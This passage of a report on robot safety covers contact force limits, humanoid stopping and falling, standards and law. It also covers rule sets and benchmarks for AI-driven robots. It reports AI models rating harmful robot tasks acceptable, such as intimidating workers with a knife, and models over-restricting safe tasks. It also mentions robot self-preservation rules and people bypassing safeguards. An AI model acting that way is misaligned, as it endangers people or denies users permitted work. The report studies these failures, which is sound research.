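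Cooney and colleagues imagine a future attack in which a humanoid pushes the attacker back on its own before police take control of it remotely. In a warehouse, it would be better to let the robot push only after a trained security officer has checked the live video and approved the push. Waiting for approval would be too slow to stop a sudden lunge, but the robot could still help in an attack that lasts minutes, and someone would be accountable for the decision. An employer should leave pushing switched off until it has such an officer and a robot that can push someone without crushing them.

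If the man drops the knife, the robot has to stop any pushing at once, or it becomes retaliation. He may only be pretending to give up, so the robot can stay between the two men, without touching either, until the colleague has left the aisle.

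## How hard may a robot touch a person, and when must it stop?

Safety standards let an industrial robot touch a worker only if it moves slowly enough that the contact should hurt little or not at all. For a medium-sized robot arm touching a person's chest, the limit is about half a metre per second. Humanoids are harder to stop safely than arms because cutting the power makes them fall, and a small humanoid that falls over releases more than a hundred times the energy allowed in such a collision with the chest.

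### Four ways to work without a fence

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016, set out four ways for people to work near an industrial robot. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists them:

- In a monitored stop, the robot halts when a person enters its area. It stays still with its motors powered until the person leaves.
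- In hand guiding, a person leads the arm by hand, for example to place a heavy car door.
- In speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure the distance to the nearest person. The robot slows down as the gap shrinks and stops before they touch.
- In power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person while it is moving, as long as the force, pressure or energy stays below a limit for that part of the body.

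Power and force limiting slows a robot down, because it has to move as if somebody were always within reach. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes systems that avoid this by monitoring separation while people are far away and limiting force only when someone comes close.

Force limiting also makes a robot harder to obstruct, because the robot can keep working slowly beside a person who is teasing it instead of stopping whenever someone is nearby.

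### Where the contact limits stand now

ISO published the first part of ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots, in 2006 and a second part, on installing them, in 2011. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues explain in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) that the 2011 edition didn't cover robots working alongside people. ISO/TS 15066 then set limits on force, pressure and speed for this work.

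Most of the specification's content is now in the standard. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), usually cited as ISO 10218-2:2025, no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only a whole application can be collaborative. For example, an arm that is harmless with a padded gripper may be dangerous with a blade. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, the new edition lists three types of collaboration: hand guiding, separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. The monitored stop remains as a safety function with its own clause, now called "monitored standstill".

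The contact limits are in Annex M, which ISO labels "informative", meaning guidance rather than a requirement. The main text still has clauses on limiting power and force and on verifying biomechanical limits, so a company can't ignore the subject. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that the annex repeats the 2016 limits unchanged.

Those limits come largely from an experiment at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed on 29 parts of the body of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. The results apply to quasi-static contact, such as a slow squeeze. For transient contact, meaning a knock lasting less than half a second, the permitted force is twice as high, except on the head and face.

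The standard applies to workplaces where public access is excluded or restricted and the people near the robot are working adults. It doesn't cover healthcare, service robots that the public can approach, or movement hazards when a robot arm is mounted on a mobile platform. Syoma's shop and most hospital corridors therefore fall outside it. The limits are still a useful guide there, but tests on 100 healthy adults are a poor basis for deciding how hard a robot may bump into a child or a frail patient.

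### How a force limit becomes a speed limit

A robot can't easily control the peak force of a collision once it has begun, so engineers convert the permitted force into a speed. They treat the robot and the struck part of the body as two masses with a spring between them, which represents the soft tissue. The derivation has four steps:

1. A robot of mass *m*<sub>R</sub> moves at speed *v* towards a stationary body part of mass *m*<sub>H</sub>. At the moment of greatest compression both move at the same speed, which conservation of momentum gives as *m*<sub>R</sub>*v* / (*m*<sub>R</sub> + *m*<sub>H</sub>).
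2. The two masses together now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before. The difference is ½*μv*², where 1/*μ* = 1/*m*<sub>H</sub> + 1/*m*<sub>R</sub>. The quantity *μ* is called the reduced mass.
3. The missing energy is in the compressed tissue. A spring of stiffness *k* that pushes back with force *F* stores *F*²/2*k*.
4. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed: *v* = *F*/√(*μk*).

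Zanella and colleagues point out that it makes no difference whether the robot then bounces off, because the force has already peaked.

For the chest, the 2016 specification gives a quasi-static limit of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. The effective mass is the part of the body that moves along with the struck area. A brief knock may therefore reach 280 newtons. The specification estimates a robot's mass as half its moving parts plus its load, so an arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 5-kilogram load counts as 15 kilograms. The sums are then:

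- Reduced mass: (40 × 15) / (40 + 15) ≈ 10.9 kg
- Highest speed: 280 / √(10.9 × 25,000) ≈ 0.54 m/s
- Energy in the chest: 280² / (2 × 25,000) ≈ 1.6 J

In this model the chest compresses by about 11 millimetres, and the force peaks after roughly 0.03 seconds. No human supervisor could react in that time, so the robot must already be moving slowly enough when it makes contact.

The limit is much lower if the person has a wall behind them. The body can't recoil, so *m*<sub>H</sub> is effectively infinite, and Zanella and colleagues recommend combining this case with the lower quasi-static force. The following speeds assume that all of the robot's chosen mass contributes to the impact, which is reasonable for a robot walking into someone but too strict for a light touch with one hand.

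| Mass behind the contact | Person can recoil (280 N) | Person is against a wall (140 N) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 kg, the arm above | 0.54 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| 35 kg, a small humanoid | 0.41 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
| 129 kg, a large humanoid | 0.32 m/s | 0.08 m/s |

All of these speeds are slower than a normal walk. A large humanoid that could pin somebody against a rack would have to move very slowly, which is a good reason to keep it away from people rather than rely on gentle contact.

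The formula can give an unsafe speed limit if its inputs are wrong. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments showing that the rule for estimating the robot's mass is often too cautious, but can underestimate the mass in some arm positions and so permit an unsafe speed. Pressure has separate limits, which a sharp tool can exceed at a force that would be harmless from a flat palm.

### Why switching off a humanoid is dangerous

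A Unitree G1 weighs about 35 kilograms. If it collapses and its centre of mass drops 0.6 metres, the fall releases 35 × 9.81 × 0.6 ≈ 206 joules, about 130 times the 1.6 joules in the chest example. Most of that energy would go into the floor and the robot's own joints, and a bystander might get only a glancing blow. But if even 1% of it went into somebody's chest, the contact would exceed the limit. The limit marks the onset of pain, so exceeding it doesn't necessarily cause an injury, but a hard metal body landing on a person can clearly injure them.

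Engineers distinguish three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. Category 2 also brings it to a controlled halt but leaves the power on. These categories describe how a machine stops, not what triggers the stop. Any of the three can be safe for an arm bolted to the floor. For a standing biped, even a category 1 stop only delays the fall unless the robot first gets into a position it can hold without power.

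Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. Conventional machines are safe when they lose power, but a biped is safe only while its balance software works. The researchers, who work for Siemens, built a conventional safety system around a G1 that moved small cubes in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell. Conveyors partly enclosed the cell, and a row of light beams, called a light curtain, guarded the open side. If someone broke the beams or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller wirelessly commanded the robot to halt on its feet. The robot could not move again until a person reset the system, unlike the driverless forklift in Washington State that restarted by itself and killed a worker.

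Engineers can estimate the reliability of everything up to that command. In a comparable Siemens system for ordinary machines, the last part is a pair of heavy-duty switches that cut the power, with about 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours. In the humanoid cell, the last part is the G1's own balance software, and nobody has established its failure rate. Ding and colleagues therefore don't claim that the whole system meets a certified safety level. They tentatively compare the halt to category 1, although a robot that needs power to stay standing seems closer to category 2.

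The robot stopped as it should each time the researchers interrupted its communications. They tested four kinds of interruption, three times each, and the robot always came to a stable stand within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. However, 12 trials without a fall are statistically consistent with a fall rate as high as 22%.

The delay also affects how much space the robot needs. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case response at about 1.1 seconds, but their figures add up to almost 1.3 seconds if the wireless message takes the longest time the system allows. The standard calculation assumes that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, so they could cover about 2 metres before the robot stands still. That is more than the length of the cell's shorter side, and it doesn't include any distance the robot walks towards the person.

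### What a shove changes

A bolted arm stays where it is when someone shoves it, because the force passes through its base into the floor, but a biped has to move its feet. A push of 100 newtons for a fifth of a second gives a 35-kilogram robot a speed of about 0.57 metres per second. If its centre of mass is 0.7 metres up, its foot then has to land about 15 centimetres away, according to the pendulum formula. If a pallet or a person's foot is in that spot, the robot may fall.

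A shove also tends to coincide with a command to stop. Anyone who shoves a robot is within arm's reach, so a robot that monitors separation should already be stopping or standing still when it most needs to step. Ding and colleagues explain that a robot with one foot in the air generally can't freeze. It has to put that foot down in the right place first, and braking too hard can knock it over. A rule that forbids all movement near people would therefore make a shove more dangerous. The robot must be allowed to take a short recovery step, and its software must keep that step slow and, if possible, away from the person.

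Software could also predict whether the robot can still stop safely. Ding and colleagues discuss a neural network that does this continuously and triggers a stop while a safe one is still possible. The network only estimates a probability, and a shove can change that probability before the robot has time to act on it.

### Robots that kneel, sit or fall softly

A robot that gets down before it loses power avoids much of the problem. Digit 5, a humanoid that the American company Agility Robotics unveiled in September 2026, does this when people come near. In the company's video, it drops to its knees when a person turns a corner (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). The headline's "fear" is a joke about a programmed safety response. Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı* explains that the robot first slows down and then, if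 the person keeps approaching, stops, sits or switches off its motors.

Sitting makes sense because the robot is heavy. Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms, so every 10 centimetres that it lowers its centre of mass reduces the energy of a possible fall by about 127 joules. Once it is sitting securely, cutting the power should no longer topple it.

According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, an earlier Digit relied on a safety controller outside its body and fell over if communication failed. Agility then put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, but customers still had to keep the robot behind barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Digit 5 is meant to work without barriers and gives visual and sound signals before it moves. The article also warns that humanoids with legs remain less predictable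 and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels.

Agility calls its aim "cooperative safety", meaning that the robot shares a space with people at a safe distance. This resembles separation monitoring and does not permit contact. It depends on detecting people early enough. If Digit 5 needed two seconds to detect someone and sit down, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 3.2 metres first, so blind corners would be difficult for it. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Launches Digit 5*, says that early access begins in mid-2027, so there is no evidence yet from ordinary workplaces. Employees will discover that they can make the robot kneel by walking up to it, and some may do so for fun.

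Other researchers try to make the fall itself less damaging. *SafeFall* (2025) describes software trained to control how a humanoid falls. In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the software cut the contact force by 68% compared with the robot's normal controller, usually by pulling in the legs and lowering the pelvis. But the goal was to protect the robot. A movement that protects an expensive joint could still bring the robot down on someone's leg, so a fall controller for workplaces would also have to steer the robot away from people.

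*Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) reports tests of a soft covering on a life-size humanoid that slipped, tripped over obstacles or lost power. The covering reduced the area of the robot's surface under more than 10 megapascals of pressure from 675 to 143 square centimetres. It also works when the software has crashed. However, 10 megapascals is 1,000 newtons per square centimetre, a level that Zanella and colleagues associate with a needle, so these results concern damage to the robot. Padding would probably also help a person the robot fell on, but it doesn't make the robot lighter.

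### The unfinished standard for balancing robots

No published ISO standard covers industrial robots that have to balance. In the proposal for a new one, ISO explains that the standard for driverless trucks excludes such robots, ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of robots moving around, and the standard for service robots doesn't apply to industrial sites. Agility proposed the new standard, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. Agility's experience as a manufacturer is valuable, but the company also has a commercial interest in rules that its own design can meet.

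The result is ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. In mid-2026 it was still a committee draft under review by ISO's experts, so nobody could yet certify a robot to it. DIN, the German standards body, also lists it as a planned European standard, with a start date of 9 January 2026.

The draft covers robots with two legs, four legs or wheels that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Manufacturers will have to address all significant hazards of intended use and of specified, reasonably foreseeable misuse. The published scope doesn't specify whether a robot must stay standing or lower itself after a stop, or how reliable its balance software must be. A second part will cover how companies install and use these robots.

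The draft leaves out robots in places open to the public, so it won't cover a humanoid in an electronics shop. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction of travel a person alone controls. That would exclude some teleoperated humanoids, although they fall as hard as autonomous ones.

### What the law requires

EU machinery law mainly binds manufacturers. Under the Machinery Directive of 17 May 2006, a machine must meet essential safety requirements before it goes on sale, including those on emergency stops, power failure, loss of stability and uncontrolled movement. The first three are hard for a two-legged robot to satisfy together, because cutting its power makes it unstable. Agility Robotics notes that Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the directive in early 2027.

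ISO standards are voluntary, but once the EU cites the European version of one in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to that standard meets the legal requirements it covers. ISO 10218-2:2025 became a European standard in March 2025, and countries must withdraw conflicting national standards by March 2027. Separately, a 1989 EU directive requires employers to assess and prevent risks to their workers.

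In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The act doesn't mention robots, so industry standards are useful evidence of which hazards an employer should have recognised. The American National Standards Institute publishes a standard for mobile robots, R15.08. Its third part, from 2026, describes what users must do to operate the robots safely. If an employer's own logs record people regularly shoving its humanoid, the employer could hardly claim not to have recognised the danger.

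### Is provocation foreseeable misuse?

Manufacturers have to plan for some misuse. EU machinery law defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the instructions don't intend but that may result from readily predictable human behaviour. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 is the first to include such misuse in its scope. Neither the legal definition nor the scope of the ISO standards mentions deliberate provocation.

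A manufacturer could object that these rules are meant for people who take shortcuts or press the wrong button, not for people who attack machines. Industrial standards are written for working adults, an employer can discipline a worker who kicks the equipment, and no robot could be safe against every attack.

But the definition covers predictable behaviour, whether or not it is innocent. Hospital staff have reportedly blocked robots and covered their sensors, and delivery companies expect passers-by to kick their robots. The 2025 standards also require protection against unauthorised access to a robot's software, so they already cover some hostile acts. Mild provocation should therefore count as foreseeable. Setting fire to a robot or cutting through its leg is much harder to predict in an ordinary warehouse, so a manufacturer can reasonably leave protection against such attacks to site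 security.

A humanoid has to recover from a push whether or not it was deliberate, since a worker who trips and falls against it can push it as hard as one who shoves it on purpose. Manufacturers should test pushes from several directions while the robot is standing, in mid-step and already stopping. They should test covered sensors separately, because a person with a tarpaulin can block several at once in seconds, which accidents rarely do. A robot that can no longer detect people should come to a safe stop instead of continuing its route.

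### The limits are not permission to push

The contact limits specify how hard an accidental collision may be. Staying below them does not justify using force on purpose, even against someone who provokes the robot. A robot could stay below the quasi-static limit while pressing 139 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, against a worker's chest to make him leave an aisle. The push would still be deliberate and would need the same justification as any other.

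The push could still cause harm if it stayed below the limit. The researchers in Mainz measured when pressure on the body begins to hurt, but not whether it makes a person lose their balance. On a loading dock or at the top of a staircase, a painless push can cause a fatal fall. The formula also doesn't account for necessity or proportionality, which determine whether a harder push against an attacker would be acceptable. ISO 10218-2 excludes law enforcement, the most obvious use in which a robot might apply force to someone against their will.

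## What rules do AI-driven robots follow, and do they work?

Most written rules would forbid a robot from hitting back at somebody who shoves it, but they differ on whether it should obey that person. In tests, the best AI models now almost never agree to a harmful request. However, they also refuse many harmless tasks, and the tests hardly cover people who provoke or attack a robot.

### Four sets of rules

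Suppose a supervisor sends a wheeled robot to carry a tall stack of boxes through a warehouse. A worker shoves the robot and says "Go away." The stack wobbles but stays up. What the robot should do next depends on whose rules it follows.

The most famous rules come from fiction. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from the 1942 story *Runaround*, give a robot three ranked duties:

1. It may not injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm.
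2. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. It must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with either of the other laws.

In 2010, a British group from technology, industry, law, the arts and social science wrote five principles for the people who design and use robots. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *Principles of Robotics*, argue that Asimov's laws don't work in practice, because a robot can't know every way a person might come to harm and even people get confused about what instructions mean. They mainly object that the laws treat robots as people, when any law should bind the humans who design and use them. Under the five principles, nobody should design robots as weapons, except for national security. Robots should comply with existing law, be safe and secure like other products, and not use an illusion of emotion to exploit vulnerable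 users. People should also be able to find out who is responsible for any robot.

In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, Bryson (2016) recalls that the academics who drafted the principles were strikingly unanimous that robots' greatest moral hazard was their charisma, because companies and governments could exploit it to make a robot seem responsible for decisions people had made.

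A year earlier, the researchers Robin Murphy and David Woods had proposed three laws that bind both people and robots. According to Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI*, people may deploy a robot only if the whole system meets the highest legal and professional standards. The robot must respond to humans "as appropriate for their roles". It should also be able to protect itself, as long as it hands over control smoothly and obeys the other two laws.

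The newest rules are "constitutions", lists of plain-language rules that developers give to an AI model. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had Google's Gemini model write many of theirs. The software took ordinary photos of homes and offices and added a hazard to each, such as a small child next to the robot. It then wrote rules that would prevent an accident and merged them into shorter lists. One list tells a robot to put people's safety before its own goals, to ask a supervisor about unfamiliar situations and not to assume the cause of a situation without enough evidence. Another tells it to move slowly and predictably near people. The researchers produced these lists for research and don't recommend any single one for general use.

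| Rules | Must it obey "Go away"? | What if leaving endangers someone? | May it protect itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov's laws | Yes, but it must obey the supervisor too | It must prevent the harm | Yes, unless this harms someone or breaks an order |
| Murphy and Woods's laws | Depends on the worker's role | Depends on the standards that the system has to meet | Yes, if it hands over control smoothly |
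| UK principles | The people responsible decide beforehand | They must design for it | Owners may protect it but not arm it |
| DeepMind's constitutions | Usually, unless the order is harmful | Safety comes before the task | The sample lists don't cover a person attacking the robot |

### Where the rules conflict

Asimov's Second Law gives the worker who shoved the robot as much authority as the supervisor who sent it. If the robot follows the latest order, anybody can cancel a delivery by shouting at it, which would make the sabotage reported in the English hospital even easier. The worker could also order the robot to drive off the loading dock, because it must put obeying orders ahead of protecting itself.

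Murphy and Woods's rule that a robot should respond to people according to their roles best handles a dispute between a worker and a delivery robot. The worker can reasonably tell the robot to back off, because they share an aisle, but only a supervisor should be able to cancel the delivery. The robot then has to identify who is speaking, and staff may object to face recognition. An employer could avoid this by letting anyone send the robot a few metres away but requiring a login to cancel its task.

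DeepMind's constitutions leave more to the AI model's judgment. One sample list tells the robot to follow instructions carefully, while another forbids it to follow harmful orders, even from an authority figure. The order "Go away" is not harmful in itself, but obeying it could be if the robot is carrying something a patient needs.

In that case, Asimov's First Law would require the robot to refuse the order, because leaving would allow harm through inaction. But a duty to prevent all harm has no natural limit, so a warehouse robot could always abandon its boxes to look for somebody in danger. The law's two halves can also contradict each other, since a robot that sees a stabbing may neither injure the attacker nor let the victim come to harm.

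Amending the law solves some of these problems but creates others. Sermanet and colleagues describe a robot that refuses to perform life-saving surgery because cutting a patient would injure him. Their software generated an amendment that would have the robot minimise harm instead of avoiding it altogether. This permits the surgery, but it would also permit the robot to injure the worker whenever it estimated that doing so would reduce total harm. The UK principles contain no general duty to rescue people. That is the better choice while robots perceive conflicts so poorly, although it means that a robot may stand by during an attack without anyone breaking a principle.

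Self-preservation causes a different problem in *Runaround*. A robot called Speedy has orders to fetch vital fuel from a dangerous place on Mercury. Obeying the order conflicts with protecting itself, so it runs in circles until a human walks into the danger and the First Law overrides both. A delivery robot could get into a similar loop if it retreated from the shove, recalculated its route and came straight back. The worker would probably take this for defiance and shove harder. A limit on how often the robot may retry the same aisle would fix the problem without a self-preservation law.

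Boden and colleagues report that the UK group deleted a phrase protecting the right of makers and owners to build "self defence" capabilities into a robot. The group concluded that no robot should ever be "armed" to protect itself, for example with a built-in taser, and acknowledged that this goes further than existing law. A shoved robot could still sound an alarm, as a car does.

Automatically generated rules can be written less carefully. For *SciFi-Benchmark*, software wrote rules based on 824 works, mostly science fiction. One rule allowed violence against humans "in immediate self-defense". Taken literally, it might let the robot shove back while the worker's hands were still on it. A language model then repeatedly listed ethical problems with the rule and rewrote it, and by the fifth amendment the rule had become the ban on harmful self-defence. Because the process created the loophole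 before removing it, the researchers have good reason to insist that people review such rules before anyone uses them.

### How written rules reach the motors

In 2009, roboticists who were asked about Asimov's laws objected that nobody could program them because they were written in English. Language models have removed that obstacle, but a written rule still has to affect what the robot's motors do, which it can do in four ways.

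The simplest way to give a robot rules is to put them in the instructions of the model that plans its actions. Anyone can read and edit them, so a factory could add a rule that its robots freeze when people are near, while a hospital could leave it out. But long lists are impractical. The constitution that scored best overall in the DeepMind tests has 128 rules and almost 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel, and the model has to process all of it before it answers.

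Developers can also train the model to follow rules. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, trained a robot model on just 200 pictures paired with physical limits, such as a maximum weight. They penalised it whenever it pointed at an object that a limit ruled out. After this training, it broke such limits less often than any other model they tested.

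Safety training can make a model too cautious, though. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on about 40,000 safety examples. Afterward, it handled 52% of single-image tasks completely correctly, up from 37%. But it also restricted 72% of the safe tasks that unfold over several images, up from 47%. It handed 56% of the problems it could have solved itself to a human, up from 7%.

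A third option is a separate checker that blocks commands before they reach the motors. Sermanet and colleagues propose a "safety brain", physically independent of the main model, that compares each command with the constitution. They haven't built the whole system, but they demonstrated a checker on live video calls. It allowed somebody to cut a banana with a knife, but when a hand was on the chopping board instead, it flagged a violation of a rule against harming living things.

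Finally, engineers can set hard limits on speed and force in the motor controller, which apply whatever command the model sends. These limits are necessary because even a harmless-sounding instruction can overload a robot arm and cause a severe accident if the hardware's fail-safes don't work, according to *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI.

Suppose a colleague is standing behind the robot, and the model mistakes the worker's outstretched arm for an attack on that colleague. Written instructions no longer help, because the model applies them to an attack that isn't happening. An instruction to protect people would make matters worse. Good training makes such mistakes rarer but doesn't limit the damage when they happen.

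A checker with its own camera and a different model might catch the mistake, but one that relies on the main model's description of the scene will approve the same unnecessary push.

The motor limits still work, because they don't depend on who is attacking whom. They can keep a mistaken push slow and weak, but they restrict justified pushes in the same way. A wheeled robot's controller could also prevent it from driving towards anything pressing on its bumper. This rule needs only a pressure reading, so it would stop the robot from shoving back even if the model's assessment of the situation were wrong. People can also deliberately bypass a model's safeguards, which is another reason not to rely on the model alone.

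### How well models recognise danger

The ASIMOV benchmark, which Sermanet and colleagues published with their constitutions, tests whether a model agrees with people about which instructions are undesirable. In one item, a school custodian has just mopped a hallway and is about to leave without putting up a warning sign. The researchers generated almost 3 million instructions from edited photos, American hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas. They set aside 2,273 for evaluation and collected human labels for 1,140.

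Without a constitution, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 83.6% of the time. With Asimov's laws it reached 85.1%, and with the novel-length constitution 87.7%. The paper's headline figure for that constitution, 84.3%, is lower because it includes a stress test on a deliberately compromised model. These gains are small, and part of them may not be real. The researchers compared 339 constitutions on the same benchmark, so the winner's score was probably partly due to luck. The model also had a clearer question to answer when it was given a constitution, because it had to say whether an instruction broke the rules rather than whether it was undesirable.

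Rules that help one model may not help another. On the questions based on injury reports, Asimov's laws lowered Gemini's score from 89.7% to 87.6% but raised that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from 90.6% to 92.0%. Differences this small could be due to chance. Still, an employer that changes its robots' AI model should test the rules again.

AI models find danger much harder to recognise in video than in written descriptions. For ASIMOV-2.0, the benchmark's successor, Jindal and colleagues prepared 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos, and 164 images paired with a physical limit. The three leading models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury in about 92% of the written scenarios. On videos, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 27% lower and GPT-5 40% lower. The video results are more relevant to a robot in an aisle, which gets no written description of what is happening.

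The videos also tested whether models could identify the last moment at which a humanoid could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by an average of 0.75 seconds, long enough for somebody to walk about 1.2 metres. An error of that size may be acceptable when warning someone about a wet floor, but it is far too large when trying to stop a punch.

Models did worst at respecting a robot's physical limits. In the image tests, a model might be told that the robot can't lift more than 20 kilograms and then be asked to point to things it can lift. The models broke such limits in 39% to 75% of cases. Newer models probably do better, but a shoved robot faces this kind of problem, because it has to account for how sharply it can turn before its boxes fall off.

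### Refusing harmful orders

A robot must also be able to refuse an order. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) told four chatbots from December 2023 that they controlled a robot. The researchers asked the chatbots to rate a list of tasks, first for difficulty alone and then for both acceptability and difficulty. The list included 31 harmful tasks, such as theft and blackmail.

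| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable | Harmful tasks rated feasible |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 13 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 4 |

All four models accepted an instruction to take away people's mobility aids. Lindahl (2025), in a Carnegie Mellon University summary of the later journal version, adds that several models rated it acceptable or feasible for a robot to intimidate office workers with a kitchen knife. Azeem and colleagues count a "feasible" rating as a failure because they want the model to block harmful tasks by any available means, but a model can correctly rate a theft as feasible and still refuse to commit it. Acceptability ratings are therefore the better measure. Each model rated each task only once per version of the question, so a second run might have given different counts.

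More worryingly, some chatbots rejected the name of a crime but accepted a description of it. All four rejected "sexual predation", yet two accepted photographing a shower room every 15 minutes. A robot's planner could make the same mistake with retaliation, rejecting "punish the worker" but accepting "drive forward until the aisle is clear" while the worker is standing in the aisle.

The same researchers found prejudice in a small model, Mistral 7B, when they asked it to rate people's security risk from details such as their ethnicity, religion or disability. It gave an average probability of about 0.4 that a person was high-risk, but at least 0.5 for Black, Arab, Muslim, Jewish and deaf people, among others. A bias like this could affect whom a robot treats as the aggressor and whether it judges a shove to be an accident.

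The best models have improved greatly since 2023. EmbodiSafety, which Cui and colleagues released in November 2026, has 1,632 tasks that each show a robot's situation in one or more generated images. The model must choose to proceed, proceed with precautions, ask a question or refuse. In tasks with several images, it can also recover from a failure or call a human. To get full marks, it must choose the right response, identify the risk and propose a suitable next action.

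Of the 16 existing models tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with full marks on 56% of the single-image tasks and 62% of the others. It never simply went ahead with a harmful request, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in only 2 of 357 cases. However, Claude chose a response other than refusal in a fifth of the harmful multi-image tasks.

Small models are much less safe. RoboBrain2.0-7B, a model built for robots, went ahead with 84% of the harmful requests in multi-image tasks. Five of the models, four of them designed for robots, chose the right response less often than a program that always answered "proceed with precautions" would. A robot may have to run a small model on board if it needs instant answers or loses its network connection.

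### Too much caution

Most of the leading models' mistakes are restrictions on safe tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 restricted 49% of the safe single-image tasks and 42% of the safe multi-image ones, while GPT-6 Astra restricted 42% and 26%. Ambiguity in the tasks doesn't seem to be the reason, because independent experts who relabelled a sample rarely accepted any answer other than "proceed" for the safe tasks.

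In a warehouse, this kind of caution can lead to conflict. A robot that stops to ask a question during half of its harmless errands will often be in the way, and hospital staff have resented delivery robots for this. The worker in the example may have shoved the robot because it had been standing there for two minutes.

A model can also choose the right response but plan it badly. In multi-image tasks that required precautions, GPT-6 Astra's proposed handling was wrong in 27% of the cases where it had chosen the right response and identified the risk. For example, it might correctly identify that the boxes could fall and that the robot should leave carefully, but then propose a sharp turn.

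Calling for help is more reliable. Claude missed only 5 of the 53 cases that needed a human, although it handed over 22% of the problems the robot could have solved. When a robot is in a conflict, too many calls are better than too few, because an unnecessary call usually causes a colleague less trouble than a missed one.

Even the best scores may overstate how well AI models would do in real workplaces. GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks on 50% of the single-image tasks when it had both the image and the written instructions, and on 32% when it had only the instructions. The wording evidently gives away some of the answers, and a robot wouldn't get those hints when someone shoves it.

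### The missing tests for provocation

None of these benchmarks has a category for people who provoke or attack a robot. They mostly test whether a robot would hurt someone through carelessness or on somebody's orders. A few items come close to a conflict.

| Test | Nearest items to a provoked robot |
|---|---|
| ASIMOV | A robot has orders to ignore a curious child and keep crushing rubbish |
| ASIMOV-2.0 | People get hurt in everyday situations; the list of robot limits doesn't mention attackers |
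| *SciFi-Benchmark* | A ship's computer decides whether to let back in a crew member who suspects it |
| Azeem and colleagues | A robot frightens office workers with a knife on somebody's orders |
| EmbodiSafety | A user asks for something harmful |

*SciFi-Benchmark* should be the most useful of these, because science fiction is full of robots that turn on people. It has 51 questions with 264 possible answers, drawn from works such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Three people labelled the answers, and the main results use only the 189 they all agreed on. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched their labels 79.4% of the time without a constitution, 91.0% with Asimov's laws and 95.8% with a version that the software had amended once. The fictional machines' own decisions matched the labels only 21.2% of the time.

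Leaving out the disputed answers makes the test easier and probably removes the hardest conflicts. The questions also come from a language model's memory of the stories, which can be wrong. In *The Terminator*, the defence network Skynet attacks humanity because it sees people as a threat to its existence, but in the generated question its goal is to save the planet. The test therefore lost one of its clearest questions about violent self-protection.

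High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence of how a robot will respond to a shove. Some of the millions of generated ASIMOV instructions may involve shoves, but the published results don't report them separately. A proper test would show a model pairs of videos that differ in one detail, such as whether the worker stumbled or pushed on purpose, whether the robot was blocking an exit, or whether the person was a child. It would count needless alarms as well as aggressive responses. Researchers have little excuse for omitting such scenes, because they can safely film an actor shoving a robot.

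### Fixed rules or case-by-case judgement?

The best argument for judgement is that nobody can write a rule for every situation. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of cutting off a table leg with a chainsaw, which is fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the table. Their checker once blocked somebody from cutting a banana because a rule protected fragile items. A shove can be just as ambiguous, since the worker may be angry or may be pushing the robot clear of a pallet about to fall. If the robot had to brake whenever someone pushed it, it would stay in the pallet's path.

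Test results also offer some support for relying on judgement. Using a two-line constitution called "Good Person", amended once, a model agreed with people 88.8% of the time on the ASIMOV benchmark, slightly more often than with the 128 rules. This suggests that a capable model already contains most of what the long list adds.

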